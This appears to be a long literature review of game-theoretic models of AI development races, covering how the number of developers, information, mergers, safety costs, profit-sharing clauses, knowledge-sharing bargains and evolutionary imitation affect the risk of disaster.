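Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead gives every developer its own computing power, so a newcomer adds to the total, and assumes that a disaster at any one developer ruins them all. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A fixed 5% of its computing power goes to safety, and the rest goes to customers.

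Gan measures each developer's reluctance to slow down by a hurdle, the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before the developer accepts it. With n developers, the hurdle is

nr + κ(n − 1)Π/(Π + nB),

where r is the monthly discount rate, Π is a commercial prize for the winner, B is what each developer's business is worth without the prize, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. The first term grows with n because each developer counts only the harm to itself from the danger it adds, and its own systems account for only one nth of the total hazard. The second term grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

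| Developers | Hurdle per month | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the developers jointly. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing developers would spend 50% on capability research. The row for three racing developers is therefore an input rather than a finding, and the other rows show how the race would change from that starting point.

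The table is also based on the assumption that a newcomer adds no danger of its own, so if all developers go at the same speed, the total hazard is the same for two as for four. Gan tried having each developer add a fixed amount of hazard instead. The hurdle then peaks at three developers and falls slightly with more, because each one's chance of the prize becomes small compared with the business it already has. Developers may therefore slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rose with every added developer from one to five.

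The number of developers also affects how the others respond when one slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the first developer's commitment to do so is credible. In Gan's model, when one of n evenly matched developers slows down a little, the others follow only if the prize Π is more than n(n − 2) times the value of the existing business, B. This is always true with two developers, but the prize must be more than three times B with three developers and more than fifteen times B with five. When one developer drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a disaster and more reason to slow down. But if its chance of winning is still below a half, it also gains more than before from a further head start, which is a reason to speed up.

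*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies when firms release their AI systems. It is an unreviewed preprint that Qi calls preliminary and incomplete. In Qi's model, a system gets better and safer the longer a firm works on it, but the first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market and the others split the rest. With more firms, each follower gets less, so firms are willing to release earlier to avoid being a follower. If the first firm gets 70% of the market, the first release comes after 0.38 units of time with two firms, 0.17 with three and 0.08 with five, compared with 2.40 for a monopolist (the figures for three and five firms are this report's calculations from Qi's formulas).

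Qi calls this a "concentration paradox", in which antitrust policy works against safety. The result depends on newcomers taking customers only from the followers. If the first firm instead always got 7/3 times as much as each follower, as in the two-firm case, the first release would come at 0.38 regardless of the number of firms (own calculation).

### Stopping in a larger group

*Racing to Ruin* showed that if two developers can each see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a certain ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh extend this to larger groups by adding one developer at a time. If one of three developers stops at the ceiling, the other two see this and are left in the two-developer race, so they stop as well. Knowing this, each of the three is willing to stop. The same reasoning applies when a fourth developer is added, then a fifth, and so on.

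But the ceiling can also depend on the number of developers. In their example where developers split a growing prize according to their technology, with a sensitivity of 1, the ceiling was 3.5 for two developers. If we extend the formula to five, the ceiling rises to 4.3, because a developer with a fifth of the prize can win more of it from rivals than one with half. The chance of disaster by the time the frontier reaches the ceiling rises from 78% to 89% (own calculation).

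A larger group also needs more trust. The argument requires every developer to be certain that all the others are rational, because the danger continues if even one never stops. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of being rational, a developer with one rival can be 90% sure that everyone will follow it, but one with four rivals only 66% sure (own calculation). Fudenberg and Koh work out the effects of slow news and limited trust only for two developers.

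### Would mergers make the race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of developers is to encourage them to merge. They think joint projects would also reduce enmity, and less enmity lowers the risk in all three information cases. They add that dividing developers would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the separated teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

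However, the formulas compare a race between five developers with a race between two, as if three had left and taken their talent with them. If those three merged with others instead, the best team would probably still be in the race.

Suppose four developers with private information merge into two pairs, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6. Each pair has the capability of its better member, and neither pair knows the other's capability. Each pair then does best by setting its safety level to x/(1 + 2e), up from x/(1 + 3e) for four separate developers. The winning pair still has the capability of the best of the four developers, but it faces less competition.

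| Private information, e = 0.5 | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk at μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate developers | 0.68 | 0.0060 |
| Two merged pairs | 0.60 | 0.0025 |
| Two developers, after two leave | 0.56 | 0.0208 |

These figures are this report's own calculations. At μ = 6, the risk more than triples if two of the four developers leave the race, but falls by more than half if the four merge into two pairs. The private-information reversal is therefore a reason to worry about developers leaving the race, but not about mergers that preserve the best team's capability.

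With public information, a merger can raise or lower safety, depending on which developers merge. Suppose the capabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with e = 1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it merges with the second developer and the new team has capability 0.9, the lead and the safety level both rise to 0.6. If the second and third developers merge instead, and reach 0.9 by sharing what they know, the lead disappears and both sides drop all precautions (own calculation). A merger of followers can thus create a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the model.

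Shared knowledge and equipment can also make a merged developer faster. In Gan's comparison of three developers with two, removing the third developer also removes its computers. If two developers instead pooled their computers and still spent half of the total on capability research, their takeoff would last 14.4 months instead of 18 (own calculation from Gan's formula). They would have less reason to hurry, but the merger would lengthen takeoff only if they slowed down enough to add more than those 3.6 months back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support mergers more directly, because they keep total resources the same as the number of firms changes.

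Developers could get some of the benefits of a merger while remaining separate. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's research moves them all towards the same danger, so each takes into account all the hazard it adds. The developers slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there are. Publishing findings is different from publishing how capable each developer is, which can make a close race worse in the original model. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, developers keep some research private and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

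The common rule would also leave the companies separate, though competition law might be an obstacle to it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to regular meetings on safety standards. Gan notes that even this commitment may raise antitrust concerns, and argues for treating agreements on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

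None of these models includes the danger of concentrated power. In the original model, a safe AI is a complete success for its owner and a partial success for its rivals, and nobody else has a payoff. Only one developer finishes, so a merger doesn't change how many hold the technology at the end. If being first is less decisive than the model assumes, several developers might end up with powerful systems and be able to check one another, and a merger would remove some of those checks. At μ = 1, merging four developers into two raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.32 to 0.40. That merger would benefit society only if the greater concentration of power reduced the value of a safe outcome by less than a fifth (own calculation).

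## The price of safety and the reward for winning

Developers in the original model give up more safety when precautions slow them down a lot and when they badly want to beat each other. The importance of capability, μ, determines how much precautions slow developers relative to the range of capabilities, and doubling μ halves this relative slowdown. Enmity, e, determines the reward for winning.

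The table gives the risk of disaster for two developers without information, where each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e) (own calculation).

| Enmity (e) | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Here, as with public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so halving enmity lowers it as much as halving the price of safety. With private information, the price of safety matters more than enmity. Starting from e = 1 and μ = 0.5, where the risk is 0.83, halving enmity lowers it to 0.78, while halving the price of safety lowers it to 0.67 (own calculation).

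### Does cheaper safety always lower the risk?

In the original model, better safety methods never raise the risk, whatever the developers know. But the danger in that model depends only on the winner's precautions. If more powerful systems are also more dangerous, a developer can respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful system, which could raise the risk.

Economists call this risk compensation. Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that the effect can occur without a race. Its model has a single developer, which chooses the capability C of the AI it deploys after other people have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), and the developer's payoff is C + k if catastrophe is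 avoided and 0 otherwise. The constant k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe.

The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, or 0 if that is negative. If k is 0, the developer raises capability in proportion to safety work, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63% however much safety work people do. If k is 1, more safety work can raise the chance of catastrophe. With S = 1, the developer deploys nothing and there is no danger. Raising S to 2 makes the technology worth using, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 39%. With S = 4 it is 53% (own calculation from the post's formula).

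This requires a developer that is holding back. Suppose k is 0 but the developer can't build anything with a capability above 1. Once S passes 1, the developer can't use further safety gains to build a more capable system, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to 39% at S = 2 and 22% at S = 4 (own calculation). A commenter on the post objected that AI developers show no such restraint and perhaps never will, in which case safety work is simply good. The post's author largely agreed about the present, but thought restraint could become common once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. If developers adopted the pacing that Amodei has called for, they would be holding back in this sense, and a modest safety advance could lead them to speed up.

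Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* makes the same distinction for competing companies, using a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance. Companies far from their "performance boundary", the point where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, may use a safety breakthrough to deploy more powerful systems, which can cancel the benefit. Companies already at the boundary can't, so the breakthrough lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore do the most good where companies care least about safety. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would raise the total risk, because this happens in the model only with a particular rule for who wins and a breakthrough that works at every level of performance.

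### The safety tax and the price of compute

The "safety tax" is the extra cost of an AI system that does what people want, compared with an equally capable one that may not. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends y units on safety and z on performance, then

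performance = B × z^β,

odds of causing no disaster = A × y^α / performance^θ.

A and B measure how productive a developer's safety and performance research are, α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power, and θ is the safety tax. At θ = 1, a system with 1% more performance needs about 1% more safety output to stay as safe. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

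Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1, and developers lose only the prize in a disaster. With A = 1.41 and B = 1, each of two developers has 2-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster, and the overall risk is 0.56. If researchers double A and the developers don't react, the odds double to 4 to 1 and the risk falls to 0.36. In equilibrium, though, each developer spends 82% more on performance and 4% less on safety. This cancels a little under half of the safety gain, so the risk falls only to 0.45 (own calculation).

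Jensen and colleagues were mainly interested in the price of computing power. When it falls, developers buy more for both purposes. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of safety by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β at 0.5, that is 1.19 at θ = 0.5 but 0.84 at θ = 1.5 (own calculation), so cheap computing power helps safety only when the tax is low. They found that, for identical developers, a higher price improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The paper's introduction has this condition the wrong way round, though the derivation is clear. They tested this and their other claims by computing equilibria for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

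A government or cloud provider might instead make computing power cheaper for one developer. A large enough discount makes the race as safe as anyone likes, because the favoured developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. This assumes that performance has no value except for winning. A small discount can make things worse, and whom to favour depends on the tax:

- If one developer is better at producing performance and the tax is moderately high, it is best to favour that developer, since a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. If the tax is very high, no discount at all is best.
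- If the tax is low and any developer can cause a disaster, favouring the weaker developer is safer than favouring the stronger one. A bigger gap would only push the weaker one to cut corners.
- If one developer thinks safety is hard and the other thinks it is trivial, it is safer to favour the worried one, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster and their beliefs differ enough.

Worry about how bad a disaster would be has a different effect from worry about how hard it is to prevent. Jensen and colleagues found that in many cases it is safer to subsidise the developer that is less worried about how bad a disaster would be. That developer takes more care once it has a comfortable lead, and the more cautious one won't cut its precautions much to keep up.

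### When a safety gain brings in the laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) shows how a safety gain can change who takes part. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has fully mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster.

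In one example from the draft, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. The weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time. The most powerful version is more dangerous, but researchers can make it safer. The behaviour and approximate thresholds below come from the draft, while the overall risks are this report's calculations from the draft's parameters.

| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
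|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both use the most powerful version | 9.6% |
| 15% | Both always use the most powerful version | 16.0% |

The laggard joins in when the danger of the most powerful version falls below about 17%. Until then it waits, because the most powerful version it can build is the only one it can use, and the gamble isn't worthwhile. Below the threshold, further safety gains lower the overall risk again, since no state can become any less cautious. But even when that version's danger is 5%, the same as the weaker version's, the overall risk is 5.3%, which is higher than when that version's danger was 25% (own calculation). This is because the states now use the technology immediately, whereas before they usually waited until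 one of them had mastered it.

These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so they don't result from bad luck or poor coordination. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or make the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. A similar concern about lowering the hazard rate applies in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, although the developers there always want to advance and choose only how fast.

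Lowering enmity is a more reliable way to reduce risk, because in this model it never raises the risk in the least dangerous equilibrium. However, it makes safety gains more likely to backfire, because friendlier states already hold back more.

The draft also qualifies the original model's result that close races are the most dangerous. According to the public abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology until it has caught up, so catching up increases the danger. But a very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success will use the technology while it is still behind. Catching up lets it get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the risk. The original model doesn't capture this effect because capability in that model makes a developer faster but never makes its AI safer.

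### Sharing the profits

Developers would have less reason to skimp on safety if the winner had to share its prize. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate much of their profits to good causes if those profits ever become extremely large. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the original model.

The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Donation enmity, d, measures how little the developers value those donations. At d = 0 a donated dollar is as good to a developer as its own, and at d = 1 it is as worthless as a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, the payoffs are

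- winner: (1 − τd)s
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e)s + τ(1 − d)s.

With e = 1, d = 0.2 and half the prize donated, the winner gets 0.9s and the loser 0.4s, where before they got s and 0. Losing is now 56% as bad, relative to winning, as it was. In general, developers choose their precautions as if enmity had shrunk to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Everything else in the model stays the same. If the safety level would be s without a clause, the smallest share that produces full safety is

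τ = (1 − s)/(1 − ds).

In the most dangerous case in the first table, e = 1, μ = 0.5 and developers without information choose a safety level of 0.25. With d = 0.2, donating 79% of the prize eliminates the risk and raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.125 to 0.74 (own calculation). The payoff rises even though the winner gives most of the prize away, because there is now certain to be a prize and the loser also values the donations.

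With public information, the required donation depends on the size of the lead. A leader with a safety level of s = 0.3 would need to donate 74% at d = 0.2, and its payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.85 (own calculation). A leader gains from the clause whenever d is below 1/(1 + s), which is always at least 0.5. If the developers have to sign before they learn their capabilities, only a 100% pledge guarantees full safety, since the lead might be tiny. Bova and colleagues found that two developers would still sign at μ = 2 and e = 0.5 if d were at most about 0.4. At μ = 1 and e = 1 the limit is 0.83 (own calculation), because developers gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

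A developer might hope that the others sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues would prevent this free-riding by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, though a single refusal then blocks the arrangement.

Getting the winner to pay is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such an advantage might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. Bova and colleagues also assume that the prize can be divided like money, which may not be true of military or political power.

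They conclude that an early pledge is credible, because developers who later learn their capabilities would still prefer the clause they signed to none. That seems too optimistic for leaders. A leader that can already take full precautions gains no safety from the clause and loses what it gives away. In their standard case of μ = 2 and e = 0.5, with a 100% pledge and d = 0.4, the leader would get 0.6 under the clause and more than that without it whenever its lead exceeded 0.3. The leader would therefore do better without the clause in 72% of races, compared with only 16% at μ = 1 and e = 1 (own calculations). The clause is most stable in the dangerous races where it matters most, but in milder races the developers would need a way to hold the leader to its promise.

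### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, describes a deal made before the race is over. The laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive such help and agree not to build them. About 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances also explain some of this restraint, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

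Neither side can go to court if the other breaks the agreement, so it holds only if each side prefers keeping it to returning to the race. Cash payments don't meet this condition. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start.

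Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race. According to Stafford and Trager, this continuing threat makes the leader keep its side of the bargain. The laggard keeps its side because it would otherwise lose access to the discoveries.

The original model with public information gives a rough idea of what the threat is worth (own calculation, at e = 1). With a lead of 0.2, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2 if its rival races but full precautions if the rival stays out, so the rival's restraint is worth 0.8 to the leader. That value falls to 0.4 at a lead of 0.6 and to zero at a lead of 1. A leader that pays in cash while its lead grows from 0.2 to 1 will therefore stop paying, whereas one whose sharing holds the lead at 0.2 always has 0.8 to lose.

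Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for technological supremacy are high, a bargain is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the laggard can't compel the leader to make a deal, and if it is too small, the laggard presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. When near-term advances are worth little, though, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out of the race.

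The bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring by either side. Concealing a discovery is expensive because the leader usually can't sell products based on it. The two sides would also have to decide what to share. Stafford and Trager suggest sharing either everything discovered before a certain date or particular milestones on a schedule.

The closeness that sustains the agreement also makes its collapse more dangerous. If the agreement collapses when the lead is 0.2, the risk in the original model is 0.8. If the leader had shared nothing and its lead had grown to 0.6, the risk would be 0.4 (own calculation).

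### If a disaster harms only the winner

The models described so far assume that a disaster harms every developer, but some failures mostly harm whoever deployed the technology. For example, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft.

To adapt the original model, suppose the winner still gets 0 if its AI fails, but the loser gets 1 − e whether the winner's AI fails or not. A developer that considers skimping now compares its own safety level, s, with a secure 1 − e, where before it compared s with (1 − e)s. The same balance of gain and loss gives these safety levels, each capped at 1:

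- No information: 1 − e + μ/2.
- Private information: 1 − e + x/2, for a developer with capability x.
- Public information: 1 − e + Δ, for a leader with lead Δ.

At an enmity of e = 1, nothing changes, because a loser gets 0 either way. At lower enmity, the race becomes much safer. The table shows the risk at e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. The formulas and figures are this report's own calculations.

| Information | Disaster harms both | Disaster harms the winner only |
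|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Private | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Public | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A developer can safely let a reckless rival win if the harm falls only on the rival. If the harm is shared, losing to a reckless rival is nearly worthless, so each developer's recklessness gives the other a reason to compete harder.

Developers would be even more careful if a rival's failure helped them. If a loser got the full payoff of 1 when the winner's AI failed, the risk without information at e = 1 and μ = 1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.25 (own calculation).

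Stafford and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which harm falls only on the state that causes it. The leader then has no reason to hurry just to stop a reckless laggard from deploying first. Competition still leads both states to take more risk than they would alone, and a safety gain can still backfire.

### How much is winning worth?

The case for racing often rests on the belief that the winner will dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace it to four assumptions:

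- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Controlling AGI while competitors don't gives a state a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control of the rest of the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing already or soon will be.

If all four are true, racing looks like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

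Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring complete domination. If it didn't, the losers could resist together and eventually catch up, so losing would be much less frightening. They also argue that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. For instance, a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to start a war to prevent it.

The dilemma disappears if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, for example, a state should still race when its rival races but hold back when its rival holds back (own calculation). Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, and the problem is whether the states trust each other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think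 cooperation and deterrence can influence the opponent's choice.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the military side of the dispute. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could neutralise an opponent's nuclear weapons, either by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon replies that the opponent could defeat these attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

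Defenders of racing can answer that a small lead might not stay small. If AI systems take over AI research, each advance could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming before spying or countermeasures had any effect. They can add that racing would bring the large benefits of AGI sooner, and that slowing down may not improve safety much if alignment researchers need to study the most capable systems.

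Developers may also cut precautions without being sure of domination. Suppose a developer gives domination a 30% chance, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if the winner would dominate but only 20% as bad otherwise. Its average enmity is then 0.44. With no information and μ = 0.5, two such developers face a 43% risk of disaster, compared with none if they had ruled domination out (own calculation). They would take full precautions only if sceptics persuaded them that the chance of domination was about 6% or less.

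In the original model with public information, a leading state that doubts the value of winning gains little safety unless its rival doubts it too. The leader's precautions depend on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether undercutting is worthwhile. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can take full precautions if the follower's enmity is 0.2. If the follower's enmity is 1, the leader is limited to a precaution level of 0.2, however little the leader itself minds losing (own calculation).

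Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it. They quote Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", with which he tells a rival that losing would be very bad.

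## Races with repeated choices and imitation

In the original model, each developer chooses its precautions once and calculates the best choice from what it knows. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead choose whether to follow safety precautions in every round of a race, and they pick a strategy by copying competitors that do well. The preprint later appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the group has extended the model several times.

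They also changed who suffers when something goes wrong. An unsafe developer can have a "personal setback", which destroys everything it has earned, but its rival loses nothing. In the original model, a disaster harms both.

### The rules of the race

Two developers race to complete W steps. In every round, each plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer pays a cost, c, and completes one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which the two share if they finish together. The loser gets none of the prize, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. The developers also sell products during the race, dividing a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds.

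Unsafe play carries two risks:

- Detection: in any round, others may find out that a developer is unsafe. It then earns nothing in that round, and a rival that escapes detection takes the whole market.
- Setback: a developer that plays unsafe throughout has a probability p of losing all its earnings, including the prize. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is half as large.

Han and colleagues consider three strategies: always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and being conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

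In the main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000. A short race has 100 steps, so two safe developers need 100 rounds and two unsafe ones need about 67.

### How strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory began as a way to study animals. It replaces the two calculating players of ordinary game theory with a population whose members each follow a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which applies it to AI safety, distinguishes a biological interpretation, in which successful strategies spread because their users have more offspring, from a cultural one, in which individuals change their strategies. Han and colleagues use the cultural interpretation.

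Their population has 100 developers, who race in pairs. From time to time, a developer with average payoff f compares itself with another whose average payoff is g, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))).

The constant β sets how strongly success influences copying. At β = 0, a developer copies the one it compares itself with half the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 0.1 and a setback chance of 0.6, in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the unsafe ones average 45.7 per round and the safe ones 26.2. A safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with a probability of 88%, while an unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches with a probability of 12% (own calculation).

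Developers try a strategy at random so rarely that the whole population normally settles on one strategy before it happens again. To find which strategy prevails in the long run, Han and colleagues compare how likely a single safe developer is to convert an unsafe population with how likely a single unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In a large population, the result depends on which strategy is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more against a rival equally likely to use either.

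### The three regions of a short race

In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the market, so we can ignore the market when deriving the conditions. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, which gives each B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers share it after only W/s rounds, but each keeps its half with probability 1 − p. They therefore get (1 − p)sB/(2W) each. Safety is better for both when

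(1 − p)s < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.

To see which strategy spreads, we can add up what each earns against the two kinds of rival. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, or three halves in total, with the same adjustments for speed and setbacks as before. Safety therefore spreads when

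3(1 − p)s < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They separate three regions:

- Compliance, above 0.78: safety is best for both developers, and it prevails.
- Dilemma, from 0.33 to 0.78: safety is best for both, but unsafe play spreads.
- Innovation, below 0.33: unsafe play earns both developers more, and it prevails.

The table shows a developer's average payoff per round in the main example, with a detection chance of 0.5. The figures were calculated for this report using the paper's formulas.

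| Setback chance | Region | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Compliance | 51.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | Dilemma | 51.0 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | Innovation | 51.0 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 |

At a setback chance of 0.6, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Conditional safety doesn't solve this in a short race. By the time a conditionally safe developer responds, its unsafe rival is half a step ahead. Matching the rival's speed from then on doesn't close the gap, so the rival still takes the whole prize.

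Detection doesn't help much either, because an unsafe developer that is caught loses only one round's income and none of the prize. If it lost all its winnings, as it does after a setback, a detection chance of about 0.9% per round would be enough for safety to prevail when the chance of a setback is 0.6 (own calculation).

The dilemma region grows as the number of developers increases, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones. For N developers, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. With five developers, the threshold is 0.94, so safety prevails only when an unsafe developer is almost certain to have a setback.

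Han and colleagues also modelled the case where an unsafe developer's setback destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a safe developer has already lost the prize if its rival is unsafe. But Han and colleagues did not let one unsafe developer's setback harm another unsafe developer. If it could, and setbacks struck independently, unsafe play would be better for both only if the chance of a setback were below 0.18, instead of below 0.33 (own calculation).

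### Why regulating every race can do harm

In the compliance region, a rule that enforces safety changes nothing, because developers already act safely. It makes developers better off in the dilemma region and worse off in the innovation region. For example, at a setback chance of 0.2, it would reduce each developer's payoff from 61.2 to 51.0 per round. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should find out which region a race is in before they act.

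However, the innovation region exists only because the model measures payoffs per round, so the same prize is worth more when it comes sooner. Over a whole race at a setback chance of 0.2, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, while two unsafe developers earn an average of 4,080 each. The unsafe developers do better only if they can use the 33 rounds they save just as profitably, for instance by starting another race for a similar prize. If there is only one such prize and it is worth the same whenever it arrives, safety is better for both at any setback chance (own calculation). This single-prize case seems closer to a race for transformative AI than to a series of product launches.

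The model's "social welfare" is also just the developers' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to everyone else. Even when we count payoffs per round, only a moderate amount of such harm would be needed to reverse the result. At a setback chance of 0.2, safety would be better overall if each setback did outsiders harm worth more than about a third of the prize (own calculation).

### Long races

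If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round while the market is worth 4, so developers care mainly about their current income and detection becomes important.

Suppose the setback chance is 0.1 and the detection chance is 0.6. Ignoring the prize, which hardly matters here, two safe developers each earn 1.00 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 1.15. But an unsafe developer earns 0.86 against a safe rival, while a safe developer earns 2.04 against an unsafe one because it often gets the whole market. Safety therefore prevails, even though both developers would earn more if both were unsafe. If the detection chance falls to 0.2, unsafe play prevails and each developer's payoff rises to 1.73 (own calculations).

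The dilemma is thus the reverse of that in a short race. Han and colleagues recommend restraining unsafe play in the dilemma region of a short race, but encouraging it in the dilemma region of a long race by monitoring less. They find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest payoffs when setbacks are likely.

The advice for long races partly depends on an inconsistency in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round onwards, but the formulas give it no chance of a setback, which is an unearned advantage. With no detection, conditionally safe developers can displace unsafe ones at any setback chance above 0.25, even though unsafe play is better for both developers below 0.5. If conditionally safe developers faced the same setback chance as their rivals, they could displace them only above 0.5, and the dilemma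 would disappear (own calculation). The example with a detection chance of 0.6 doesn't have this problem, because always playing safe is enough to prevail there.

### When some developers have more connections

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed developers on networks where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. They left out the conditionally safe strategy and compared three kinds of population:

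- 100 developers who are all connected to each other.
- 1,024 developers on a square grid, with four neighbours each.
- 1,000 developers on a scale-free network, where the average is also four neighbours but a few "hubs" have many more.

The grid made almost no difference. On scale-free networks, unsafe play became less common in the dilemma region of a short race, especially where a developer's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. The drop was largest at fairly high setback chances, such as 0.65, and there was none near the bottom of the dilemma region.

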